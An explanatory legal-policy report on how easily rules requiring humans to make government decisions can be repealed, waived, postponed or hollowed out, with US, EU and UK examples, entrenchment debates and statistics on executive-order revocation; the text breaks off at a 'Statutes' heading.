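# How durable are legal requirements that humans make government decisions?

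## What human-decision requirements are and the ways they can be undone

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a human being must make, approve or be able to overrule a decision. Older laws often don't say this, because only a person could have done the work. Now that computers issue benefit decisions, fraud accusations and risk scores, lawmakers and agencies in many countries have begun to write it down. The rule may be in a constitution, a statute (a law passed by a legislature), a regulation (a rule an agency issues under a statute) or an executive directive (an order, memorandum or department policy the executive issues without a legislative vote). How long it lasts depends partly on which of these contains it, and also on who can suspend it, who provides the staff to carry it out, and who can decline to apply it.

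### Deciding, approving, intervening

The strictest rules reserve the decision itself for a person. In a January 2021 letter, the US Department of Labor told state unemployment offices that findings of fraud or overpayment "may not be made using automated systems". Merit staff, civil servants whom the state hires and promotes on ability, had to make those findings and do the analysis of facts that leads to a decision on eligibility. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of automation in American benefit programs, concludes that the letter appears to rule out even software that helps an official analyse a case.

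A rule that requires only human approval leaves more of the work to software, which gathers the facts and prepares an answer that takes effect once a person signs. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-aid program, works roughly like this in states that use software robots. A study for the federal agency in charge concluded that a robot may "stage the case" for an eligibility worker but may not authorize, deny or change a benefit. Agreeing is the easy course for an official who starts from a prepared answer instead of deciding from the file.

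The weakest rules let a machine decide or recommend as long as a person monitors it and can intervene, an arrangement usually called human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Where its exceptions allow such a decision, the person affected can ask for a human to review it.

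Real texts are often hard to place on this scale. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The word "solely" makes for weak protection, because a law that uses it, read literally, doesn't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement. The wording of American bills varies even more. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists requirements that a human be the "final" decisionmaker, bans on "solely relying" on AI, and duties of "oversight", "review", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review".

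### One example at each legal level

The clearest constitutional example is a proposal that failed. In August 2024, campaigners in the Swiss canton of Zurich submitted signatures for a constitutional right to digital integrity, which included a right not to be judged by a machine. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* (2025) also contains a milder alternative, under which a natural person, and not an algorithm alone, should "as a rule" make decisions that restrict fundamental rights. Voters rejected both on 30 November 2025, according to Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025).

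For SNAP, the Food and Nutrition Act of 2008 requires that the state personnel who certify applicants be merit staff, meaning civil servants hired under a merit system. The Food and Nutrition Service, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that runs the program, reads the Act and its regulation together as allowing only these employees to conduct interviews and make the final eligibility decision. Congress first required merit staff in federally backed benefit programs in 1939 to stop states from filling benefit offices through political patronage, and the rule excludes machines only because a machine cannot be a civil servant.

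The regulation under that statute is more specific. According to eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, state merit employees must conduct the interviews, and volunteers and other outsiders may not certify anyone. There are exceptions for certain households on federal income support, for rural Alaska and for disaster victims. A separate regulation requires states to notify the Food and Nutrition Service when automated systems take over a substantial part of merit staff's work. Ho and colleagues point out that this rule requires states to report the automation but doesn't limit it.

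Some requirements are set by executive directive, such as memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or services. Agencies that use such AI must follow minimum practices. According to the National Law Review, these include testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal.

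### Why people want a human in the chain

A government acts through its officials, who can refuse an order, delay it, leak it to the press or testify about it later. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists reasons American officials have to do so: the law protects them from dismissal if they refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they do, and they have their own moral and political commitments. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up.

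An AI system has none of these reasons by default. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to have its systems built for obedience and secrecy unless the law requires otherwise, and such systems could act faster than a court can order them to stop. A human-decision requirement keeps someone involved who can refuse, but it doesn't ensure that they will. It also slows government action, including lawful policies that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open when such requirements are worth having.

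### Six ways to undo a rule

Repeal is the simplest way to undo a requirement. A body with the power to remove the rule does so. For an executive directive, this is also called revocation or rescission. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had told agencies, among many other things, to issue guidance on keeping automated benefit systems in line with merit-staff rules.

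A government can also replace a requirement with a weaker one. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from LOTI, London's office for public-sector technology, explains that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the Article 22 limits, except where sensitive categories of data are used, and so opens important public tasks to fully automated decisions.

Postponement delays when a rule takes effect without changing its wording. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's human-oversight duties for AI systems the Act calls high-risk. A long gap between passing a law and its taking effect does much the same. South Africa passed a data protection law with a default ban on solely automated decisions in 2013, and the ban took effect in 2020.

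A waiver is official permission not to follow a rule that stays in force for everyone else. The Food and Nutrition Service's memo *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (14 May 2026) invites states to propose demonstration projects in which staff from outside the merit system certify applicants. The merit-staff rule is also the rule that reserves certification to a human, though the memo is about using other people, not machines.

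Non-enforcement means the executive decides not to apply or carry out a rule that is still law. It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from lateness. Under M-25-21, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, others had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

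Finally, a requirement can weaken in practice, when the rule stays in force but humans rarely make the decision or make it only in name. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated fraud system accused about 40,000 people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Most cases got no human review before they took effect, and a later analysis put the error rate at 93 percent. Federal merit-staff rules remained in force throughout. Budget cuts can also weaken a requirement, even without new software. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, attributes the view in the title to a technology official at the USDA, the department responsible for SNAP.

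### The benefits officer

A hypothetical statute has one operative sentence, which forbids stopping any welfare payment until the district benefits officer has personally decided that it should stop. States are already turning to automation in this kind of work. Ohio worked with the consultancy Deloitte on a software robot to automate tasks such as discontinuing food aid. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in SNAP cases. States also have a financial incentive to automate, because most of those with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs themselves. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent.

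Now suppose that software has marked one family's payment for termination.

| Way of undoing the rule | What changes | What happens to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature deletes the sentence | The software stops the payment; no officer sees the case |
| Replacement by a weaker text | "Has personally decided" becomes "may review on request" | The payment stops at once; the family can ask the officer to look afterwards |
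| Postponement | The start date moves back two years | Until then, the same as under repeal |
| Waiver | The welfare ministry exempts one district for a pilot project | The outcome depends on the family's address |
| Non-enforcement | The ministry lets the software stop payments and disciplines nobody | The payment stops unlawfully, and the family has to find a court that will hear the case |
| Weakening in practice | One officer receives 400 files a day | The officer signs |

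The case in the last row would be the hardest to prove in court. An officer who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet the ministry can truthfully report full compliance because every file is signed. Some evidence suggests that the officer would seldom reject the system's recommendation. Green reviews studies in which people deferred to automated advice, including one in which London police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Those studies concern older and cruder tools. A better system would make fewer errors, which would probably give the officer less reason to look for them.

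A family reading the statute book would learn if the requirement had been repealed or weakened, or if its date had changed, but might never learn of the other ways it can be undone.

### Who holds the six powers

In the invented case, the legislature controls repeal, replacement and normally postponement, though the formal steps differ by legal level. The ministry decides whether to enforce the rule and how many officers to hire, and it can grant waivers if the statute lets it. Such a permission can be broad. The statute for SNAP, the American food aid program, lets the USDA "waive any requirement" to the extent that a pilot project needs it, as quoted by the National Agricultural Law Center. In March 2026, five recipients sued over waivers of a different kind, which let states exclude more items from what SNAP will buy. They claim, among other things, that the department exceeded this authority.

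If the officer's rule were moved into a ministry directive, the ministry could use any of the six ways of undoing it without the legislature. M-25-21 comes close to this arrangement. The budget office wrote it and can withdraw it, rewrite it or change its dates, and each agency's chief AI officer may grant waivers. At the National Archives, that official may do so only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses.

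The executive also interprets the memorandum. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, says that AI output is generally not a "principal basis" for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Such a use would fall outside the high-impact category, so the minimum practices would not apply. The office adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use. However, the agency that employs the official is the first to judge whether the review was independent enough.

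People want these rules as a check on the executive, but the executive can often undo them in several ways. It may be able to change a rule, control the staffing it depends on, or decline to follow it, so it is unclear how far such rules can restrain the executive.

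## What the law requires before each kind of rule can be repealed or waived

Removing a human-decision requirement from American law can take the agreement of 38 states or one person's signature, depending on where the rule stands.

### Repeal in the United States

Amending the US Constitution requires a proposal and then ratification. Justia's *Article V of the U.S. Constitution. Mode of Amendment* says that Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, or must call a convention to propose one if the legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of 50) apply for it. Three-quarters of the states, currently 38, must then ratify the amendment through their legislatures or special conventions, so thirteen states could block the repeal of a constitutional rule by not acting. GPO, the federal government's publishing office, adds that the Supreme Court expects ratification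 within "some reasonable time" and that Congress has often set a limit of seven years. News 13, a Florida news channel, notes that the president has no constitutional role because the resolution never goes to the White House.

No clause of the Constitution explicitly requires a human decision. The text vests the executive power in "a President", gives the Senate the power to try impeachments, and lets judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour". Its drafters assumed that all of these would be people. The eligibility clauses come closest to a requirement, since only a "Person" of the right age and citizenship can be a president or a senator, and a court would probably conclude that a machine can't hold either office. It is much harder to derive a rule about how much of the work the officeholder must do, because a president who signs whatever a program recommends is still the one signing.

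The amendment thresholds protect these clauses from repeal but do little to stop them from being weakened in practice. Courts can provide some of the missing protection through interpretation, as France's Constitutional Council did for self-modifying algorithms in 2018, but a later court can abandon an interpretation without an amendment.

Repealing a federal statute takes another statute. Both houses must pass the same text by majority vote, and it becomes law if the president signs it. If the president returns it unsigned, two-thirds of each house can still enact it. If the president does nothing for ten days, Sundays excluded, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned. Kitchen sets out these steps in an article on waiver powers. In the Senate, a bill usually needs the agreement of sixty of the hundred senators to reach a vote, because the cloture rule requires that many to end debate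 on most bills. A minority can otherwise block the vote by keeping the debate open (the filibuster).

The filibuster is easier to remove than it may seem because it rests on a rule of one chamber. Simple majorities of senators removed the sixty-vote threshold for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and a majority could do the same for bills. Budget bills can already pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, which Congress used in 2025 to make states share the cost of SNAP errors. Such a bill could repeal a human-decision requirement only if the repeal's effect on the budget were more than incidental, and its sponsors could point to the salaries saved. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a blog post on congressional procedure, lists other obstacles a chamber can create for a bill, such as compulsory hearings or limits on when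 members may introduce it.

The veto mostly helps the executive. A president who dislikes a human-decision statute can't repeal it alone, but can veto a bill to tighten it and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. A loophole in such a statute may therefore last a long time.

A federal agency can repeal a regulation without legislators' approval. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make rules, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with a statement of its reasons. Courts can set aside a repeal that the agency has not adequately explained. The Supreme Court did this in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, after the Reagan administration withdrew a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts.

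An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", and the APA exempts rules about "loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", which would include many requirements that humans make welfare decisions. The Department of Health and Human Services had voluntarily followed the procedure for such rules since 1971 but stopped in 2025. The SNAP statute still directs the USDA to use notice and comment for that program's rules. Congress can also cancel a recent regulation under the Congressional Review Act, by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster and the president can sign. The agency may not then reissue substantially the same rule.

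A president can revoke an executive order or memorandum by signing another one. No comment period, vote, or statement of reasons is required. A department head can revoke the department's own directives in the same way. Neither can change a statute this way, so if Congress has also required a human to make the decision, that requirement still applies after the order or directive is revoked.

The invented rule about the district benefits officer shows how much the requirements for repeal differ between levels of law. Suppose the rule is a single sentence in US federal law and the administration wants to remove it.

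| Where the sentence stands | Who must act | Votes needed | Shortest realistic time | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress, then the states | Two-thirds of each house (290 and 67 if everyone votes), then 38 states | 100 days in the fastest case so far, the voting-age amendment of 1971; usually years | Any 13 states, by not ratifying |
| Statute | House, Senate and president | 218 in the House if everyone votes; 60 senators to end debate, then a simple majority | A few weeks, if the leaders of both houses want it | 41 senators |
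| Regulation | The head of the department | None | Six months to a year; at once if a "good cause" claim survives in court | Anyone, by commenting; affected families, by suing |
| Executive directive | The president or the department head | None | The same day | Nobody with a formal right to be heard |

The times for the statute and the regulation are rough estimates. Durability drops most between statute and regulation, because the executive can change anything below a statute without anyone else's vote. Repealing a regulation still gives the family some months' warning and official reasons to challenge in court. If the sentence were only in a directive, the family might learn of the change when the payment stopped.

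### The European Union and Britain

The GDPR and the AI Act belong with statutes, because a "regulation" in the European Union is binding legislation. Repealing one normally takes the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the Union's executive, must propose the repeal. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then both approve it, and no president can veto the result. Approval in the Council requires at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population.

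This strongly constrains any one national government. A welfare minister in Lisbon or Warsaw who dislikes the human-review rule cannot repeal it at home, and needs the support of the Commission and at least fourteen other governments to repeal it in Brussels. The constraint is weaker when governments want the same change, because they vote together on rules that bind their own offices. If most of them find a duty expensive, repeal already has much of the support it needs.

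In Britain, a majority in the House of Commons and the House of Lords can repeal any Act of Parliament, and the Commons can usually override the Lords after about a year's delay. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that "there is no law that Parliament cannot change". The government normally has a majority in the Commons, so it can usually repeal a law if its own members vote for it. A British statute requiring a human decision is perhaps as well protected from a determined government as an American regulation is, though a bill gets more public attention than most regulations do.

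### Can a legislature tie the hands of its successors?

Lawmakers who expect a later majority to weaken their rule might want to add a clause that makes repeal harder. Traditional doctrine in Britain and the United States denies an ordinary legislature the power to do this, which is called entrenchment. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that a legislature, being sovereign, has no superior on earth, and that an earlier parliament would be a superior if its acts could bind the present one. In 1879 the US Supreme Court applied the same idea to an Ohio statute that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and found the attempted entrenchment invalid. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Court discussed at length the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", but decided the case on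 other grounds, holding that the government had broken its contracts with a group of financial institutions.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues for abandoning the doctrine that a legislature cannot bind its successors. Its example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and says that only a two-thirds majority may repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause first and then the ban, so the clause must also require a two-thirds vote for its own repeal. To entrench the requirement that a benefits officer make the decision, the statute would have to require two-thirds of each house to change either that requirement or the two-thirds rule.

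They find nothing in the Constitution that forbids such a statute. Article I grants legislative powers to Congress without dividing them between one Congress and the next. Everyone accepts sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date, even though they also determine in advance what the law will be under a later legislature. Article V protects each state's equal vote in the Senate even from ordinary amendment, so the founders evidently thought it possible to bind the future.

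Posner and Vermeule argue largely from the many other ways in which old decisions constrain new ones. A later Congress that backs out of a government contract has to pay damages. A Congress that wants no bicycles in the park could replace the concrete paths with gravel, and a later majority that wanted bicycles back would have to find the money for new paths. Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow the gravel but forbid a clause that requires a two-thirds vote for repeal. They add that a government that can bind itself can borrow more cheaply, make credible promises, and give people laws they can plan around.

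A later legislature could also evade an entrenched rule without repealing it. It could get around a ban on bicycles in a park, for instance, by defining modern two-wheelers as something else or by ordering the park police to concentrate on litter. Posner and Vermeule treat this as a familiar problem of interpretation, no worse here than in tax law. It seems more serious for a requirement that a human make the decision. Congress could leave the requirement's wording alone and define "personally decided" to include approving a list of 400 names, or it could cut the budget for officers, and a court would struggle to call either a repeal.

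*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) replied to Posner and Vermeule's essay in the *California Law Review*. Other critics have argued from the Constitution's text, structure and history that its original meaning prohibits entrenchment by statute. Posner and Vermeule's textual argument is stronger than their critics', or at least as strong. The historical record is also mixed. Posner and Vermeule point out that James Madison listed laws "irrevocable at the will of the legislature" as a separate category, and that Parliament entrenched the acts of union with Scotland and Ireland, which then held for longer than many constitutions last.

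The traditional rule against legislative entrenchment is still easier to defend, mainly because Posner and Vermeule's scheme would let 51 percent of a legislature impose a two-thirds requirement that it could not have met itself. A party that had just lost an election could spend its last weeks locking in its program. A constitutional amendment is hard to remove, but it was also hard to adopt, and that is much of what entitles it to bind people who never voted for it. The gravel path example doesn't answer this objection, because there a later majority can still change course if it accepts the burden, whereas under a two-thirds clause it can't do so without winning over some of its opponents.

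Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute against a later one. If courts don't, the two-thirds clause protects the benefits officer only as long as later majorities choose to respect it, and the majorities it was meant to restrain are the most likely to ignore it.

In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) writes that entrenchment makes law stable and predictable but frustrates democratic majorities, and that legal scholars have made little progress in resolving this tension. The tension is sharper for requirements that humans make government decisions. A legislature that entrenched one today would lock in a judgment about machines that may be much better at the work in ten years. But it would also guard against an executive that might want those machines because they obey, and that concern would remain even if the machines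 improved.

A statute can have a weaker protection, a clause providing that no later law overrides it unless the later law does so expressly. The APA has such a clause. Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment, because a simple majority can still repeal the rule but has to do it openly. Without the clause, a court that found an unavoidable conflict between the requirement that an officer decide and a later law modernizing benefits would have to treat the requirement as repealed, even if no member of Congress had noticed the conflict. An express-repeal clause has few drawbacks, and a statute requiring human decisions ought to include one.

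Institutions can also make a rule hard to repeal without any special clause. Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe as "uneasy" the case for policing formal entrenchment but not this functional kind. Congress created the Federal Reserve partly to make low-inflation policy hard to change, which Posner and Vermeule also count as entrenchment. In the benefits example, a few thousand officers with a union and offices in most congressional districts would probably do more to preserve the rule than a two-thirds clause. They would also protect the rule if it were no longer useful.

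### Waivers that a legislature writes into its own laws

A statute that is hard to repeal can still be easy to set aside if the legislature has given an official the power to waive it. Barron and Rakoff (2013) describe American laws in which Congress sets detailed rules and then lets an agency decide whether they should apply. In their paper, *In Defense of Big Waiver*, they call this "big waiver" to distinguish it from minor powers to excuse particular cases.

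Barron and Rakoff's examples include the No Child Left Behind Act (the 2002 schools law) and the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law). A review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend each other's work, adds the waivers that the Obama administration offered in Temporary Assistance to Needy Families, the main federal cash-aid program for poor families.

Supporters of letting agencies waive statutory rules argue that Congress rarely manages to update its own statutes. They say lawmakers will be more willing to write a definite rule if they know an agency can relax it when it turns out badly, and that the rule then gives everyone a baseline for judging what the agency does instead. This argument has some force for requirements that humans make decisions, because a legislature unsure how far software will improve might reject a strict rule that can't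 be waived but accept one that can.

Barron and Rakoff acknowledge that waivers let legislators take credit for a rule they expect never to apply and leave the president to take the blame for waiving it. An agency can also grant waivers in exchange for something else it wants. According to Black (2015), in *Federalizing Education by Waiver?*, 80 percent of schools faced serious sanctions under No Child Left Behind by 2011, when the Secretary of Education offered to excuse states that adopted his own policies. Congress had already failed to advance those policies, and the states had no real choice. A welfare department with a similar power could waive the requirement of a human decision for states that agreed to install its software.

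Constitutional challenges to waiver powers have had limited success. The Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) because it let the president cancel parts of laws that Congress had passed. Barron and Rakoff think the constitutional worries about other waiver powers are misplaced. Kitchen argues that courts should limit these powers by applying the Constitution's lawmaking steps more widely.

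The broadest example is the power to waive laws in order to build barriers on the Mexican border. A 1996 immigration act, as Congress amended it in 2005, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security "waive all legal requirements" that the secretary "determines necessary to ensure expeditious construction". This covers statutes that other departments administer and that have nothing to do with immigration. By 2013 secretaries had waived more than thirty such statutes, including the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act, and the APA. Barron and Rakoff thought this might be the biggest waiver power Congress had yet passed, and noted that the act gives the secretary no standard for choosing which laws to waive beyond the goal of building the fence.

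Congress also restricted the courts. People can challenge a waiver only by claiming a violation of the Constitution, and the only appeal from the trial court is a petition that the Supreme Court may decline. In 2026 the secretary issued three waivers for more than 300 miles of walls and roads in the Big Bend region of Texas. The act covers areas of "high illegal entry". Despite the limits on court challenges, a federal judge blocked the waivers in October. Law360's *DHS Can't Waive Laws For Big Bend Wall, Texas Judge Says* reports the judge's finding that the department had likely exceeded its authority in an area with comparatively low illegal entry. The judge relied on the major-questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a very large power.

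The government replied in *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* (Sauer, 2026) that a claim of exceeding statutory authority is not a constitutional claim, so the judge had no jurisdiction to hear it. On 9 November 2026 the Supreme Court lifted the injunction. *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall project to resume* (García, 2026) reports that the vote was 8 to 1 and the opinion unsigned. The majority thought the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" on jurisdiction, according to *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build* (Silverman, 2026).

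The Center for Biological Diversity's *Supreme Court Clears Way for Border Wall Construction Across Big Bend* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, notes that the Court's decision is not a final ruling on whether the waivers are legal. But if the Court keeps its view of jurisdiction, the words "high illegal entry" will limit the secretary only as much as the secretary chooses.

In another Big Bend lawsuit, a local development district in Presidio, Texas, claimed that border agencies were planning to alter a flood levee without the coordination that federal law required. Two weeks after the district sued, the administration waived that law for the project, according to *Trump admin responds to border wall lawsuit by waiving a law* (Cantrell, 2026). *The Trump Administration's Border Wall Strategy* (Sivaraman, 2026), written for Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes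 the wall, calls the number of waivers over the preceding year and a half "unprecedented".

Barron and Rakoff stress that the border power serves a single construction project, and the broad waiver power over SNAP covers only pilot projects. But Congress could copy the border act, for example by telling the welfare department to install a new payment system and letting the secretary waive all legal requirements that would slow the work. The requirement that a benefits officer make the decision would remain in the statute, and an express-repeal clause might not protect it, because a waiver is not a repeal. A family could sue the day after its payment stopped and learn two weeks later that the rule it relied on no longer applied to its case.

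### Waiver by the person whom the rule protects

Even the border power doesn't extend to the Constitution, but the person a constitutional right protects can usually give it up. Article III provides that the trial of all crimes "shall be by Jury", which makes jury trial the strongest human-decision requirement in American law. Yet a federal defendant can waive the jury if the prosecutor and the judge agree, or can plead guilty and have no trial. Prosecutors encourage guilty pleas by offering lighter charges or sentences. In fiscal year 2022, according to the Pew Research Center, 2.3 percent of federal criminal defendants went to trial, while about 90 percent pleaded guilty and most of the others had their cases dismissed. The thresholds for amending the Constitution don't prevent this, because defendants can give up a jury trial without any change to the text.

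In civil cases, the waiver can be a line in a form. *Clauses and Consent* (2021), a paper on forced arbitration, describes a borrower named Griffin whose loan contract sent disputes to "an arbitrator, not a judge or jury". He later sued the lender and argued, among other things, that it had tricked him into the agreement. The judge cited his signature and sent the claims to arbitration.

A welfare office could add a similar line to its application form, agreeing to automated decisions, and a family that needs the money this month would sign it. European law partly addresses this problem. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, but its preamble warns against relying on consent when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the other party is a public authority. One more sentence in the invented statute would prevent recipients from waiving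 the officer's decision.

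## Statistical studies of how long constitutions, statutes and executive orders last

The legal steps for repeal indicate how hard a rule is to remove, but officials may rarely take even the easy steps. Political scientists have counted how often officials remove rules, but requirements that humans make government decisions are too few and too recent for a separate count. The evidence therefore comes from executive orders, statutes and constitutions in general.

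### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

Many of these studies use survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how long patients live with a disease. The researcher follows each rule from the year it began and calculates, for each later year, what share of the rules still in force ended that year. The analysis also includes rules that have not yet ended, for the years they have lasted so far. An order from 2010 that still stands, for example, has lasted about sixteen years, though its final age is unknown. Leaving such orders out would make lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lasting rules are the most likely to still be in force.

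If a rule faces the same risk of repeal every year, its average lifetime in years is one divided by that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand rules like the one about the district benefits officer each face a 5 percent risk every year. Legislators repeal 50 in the first year and 47 or 48 of the remaining 950 in the second. After ten years about 600 remain. To find the average lifetime, L, count a rule repealed during a year as lasting to the end of it. Every rule then lasts at least one year, and 95 percent of them continue with the same prospects as a new rule, so L = 1 + 0.95 × L, which gives 20 years. Half the rules are gone by the end of the fourteenth year, well before the average, because a few very old ones raise the average.

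For many rules, the risk of repeal isn't spread evenly over time. Suppose the presidency changes party every eight years and repeal happens only at those changes. A 34 percent risk at each change then matches a risk of 5 percent a year, since either way about 66 percent of the rules remain after eight years. The table compares this with a rule that faces an 80 percent risk at each change. All the numbers are illustrative.

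| Risk of repeal | When the rule began | Still in force after 1 year | Still in force after 8 years | Average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | Any time | 95% | 66% | 20 years |
| 34% at each change of party | Just after a change | 100% | 66% | 24 years |
| 34% at each change of party | One year before a change | 66% | 66% | 17 years |
| 80% at each change of party | Just after a change | 100% | 20% | 10 years |
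| 80% at each change of party | One year before a change | 20% | 20% | 3 years |

How long the exposed rule lasts depends most on when it starts. A president who signs it in the first month can expect it to last the whole presidency, but if it is signed in the last year, the successor will probably revoke it. The presidency has also changed party more often recently than the assumed eight-year interval, in 2017, 2021 and 2025. With a change every four years, the ten-year average in the fourth row falls to five.

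### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to American executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She theorized that how long an order lasts depends partly on its fixed features and partly on the changing political climate. She expected presidents to revoke the orders of predecessors with opposed views, and she expected orders signed while the other party controlled Congress to last longer because they tend to be more moderate. She found support for the theory.

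Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated Thrower's analysis and extended it to 18 January 2021, two days before President Biden took office. They found errors in the original data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Her results broadly held after they corrected these errors, but they could make the main effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by changing which control variables they included. The most consistent result was that presidents revoke the orders of presidents they disagree with. Thrower's study is therefore decent evidence about the effect of disagreement between presidents, but weaker evidence about the role of Congress.

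One reason for the instability is that revocations are not independent. In 1986 President Reagan signed a single order revoking more than 360 others, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". These made up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. A statistical model that treats them as separate political decisions will produce misleading results.

Lowande and Poznansky used a simpler design for their own analysis. From the nearly 6,500 orders of the period, they excluded ceremonial ones such as holiday closings, then checked whether a president revoked each remaining order in the next full presidential term. Over the whole period, about 75 percent of orders were never revoked. They then separated orders whose results are hard to reverse from orders whose effects a successor can change. They classed an order as hard to reverse if it releases, moves or alters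 government property, or assigns property or personnel to a specific purpose. Examples include selling land, publishing secret files and setting aside part of Nevada for bombing practice. About 41 percent of orders met this test.

Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of the hard-to-reverse orders and 30 percent of the changeable ones. With political conditions held constant, the hard-to-reverse orders were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked during the next term, when the average risk was 11 percent. The risk was about 4.5 points higher when the successor came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed when one party held both Congress and the presidency.

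Lowande and Poznansky conclude that a change of party triggers revocation mainly for changeable orders. Their estimates point that way, but the difference between the two kinds of order is not statistically significant, so the conclusion is plausible but not established. It makes sense in theory, because revoking an order about procedure changes what officials do, while revoking an order to sell a building doesn't bring the building back.

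Lowande and Poznansky classify orders that prescribe procedures or delegate authority as changeable, so a requirement that humans make decisions belongs in that category. An order requiring an officer to decide each benefit termination has no permanent effect, because officials must follow it again in every case. None of the social welfare orders in their data had hard-to-reverse results. Changeable orders have also become the norm. Before the early 1950s, most executive orders directly committed property or personnel, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has.

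Even so, 70 percent of changeable orders were never revoked. That does not reassure me that an executive order would protect the benefits officer.

Most executive orders are routine, and presidents leave them alone because no one objects to them. Most revocations in the data came from presidents of the same party as the signer, and in 29 percent of cases the signer revoked the order, which suggests routine upkeep more than policy reversal. Orders that are part of a president's political program also risk being revoked by the next president. *Between Two Fires*, a follow-up to Thrower's study, counts how many of their predecessors' orders new presidents revoked in their first year. George W. Bush revoked twenty-five of Clinton's, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump eleven of Obama's. In January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, including the 2023 order on AI.

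An executive order that has lasted a long time can still be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cite Clinton's order on environmental justice as one that lasted even though two later presidents opposed the work it began. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article appeared.

A successor can also amend or supersede an order instead of revoking it. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders changed in more than one way. Presidents altered fewer orders when they were unpopular or faced a hostile or united Congress. An order protecting the benefits officer would therefore be most at risk under a popular president whose party controls Congress.

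These figures cover only executive orders. Most of the detailed American rules on human oversight of AI are in budget-office memoranda, such as M-25-21, and department directives. Officials can replace those documents with less publicity than an executive order attracts, so they may well have a shorter life on average.

Lowande and Poznansky's case studies also show that an order's formal status can matter little. In 2009 Obama ordered the Guantanamo Bay prison closed within a year, but it stayed open throughout his presidency. In 2015 he recalled grenade launchers, tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment from local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but much of the equipment was already scrap, and the revocation had no practical effect on what police received.

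The police example is a bad sign for human-decision requirements. Suppose one president drops the rule about the benefits officer, and the department dismisses its officers and buys software. The next president can restore the rule with a signature, but the officers who knew how to read a file have found other jobs. The effects of dropping the rule are hard to reverse, while the effects of adopting it mostly aren't. A few years without the requirement might therefore do more lasting harm than a few years with it would do good.

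### Statutes

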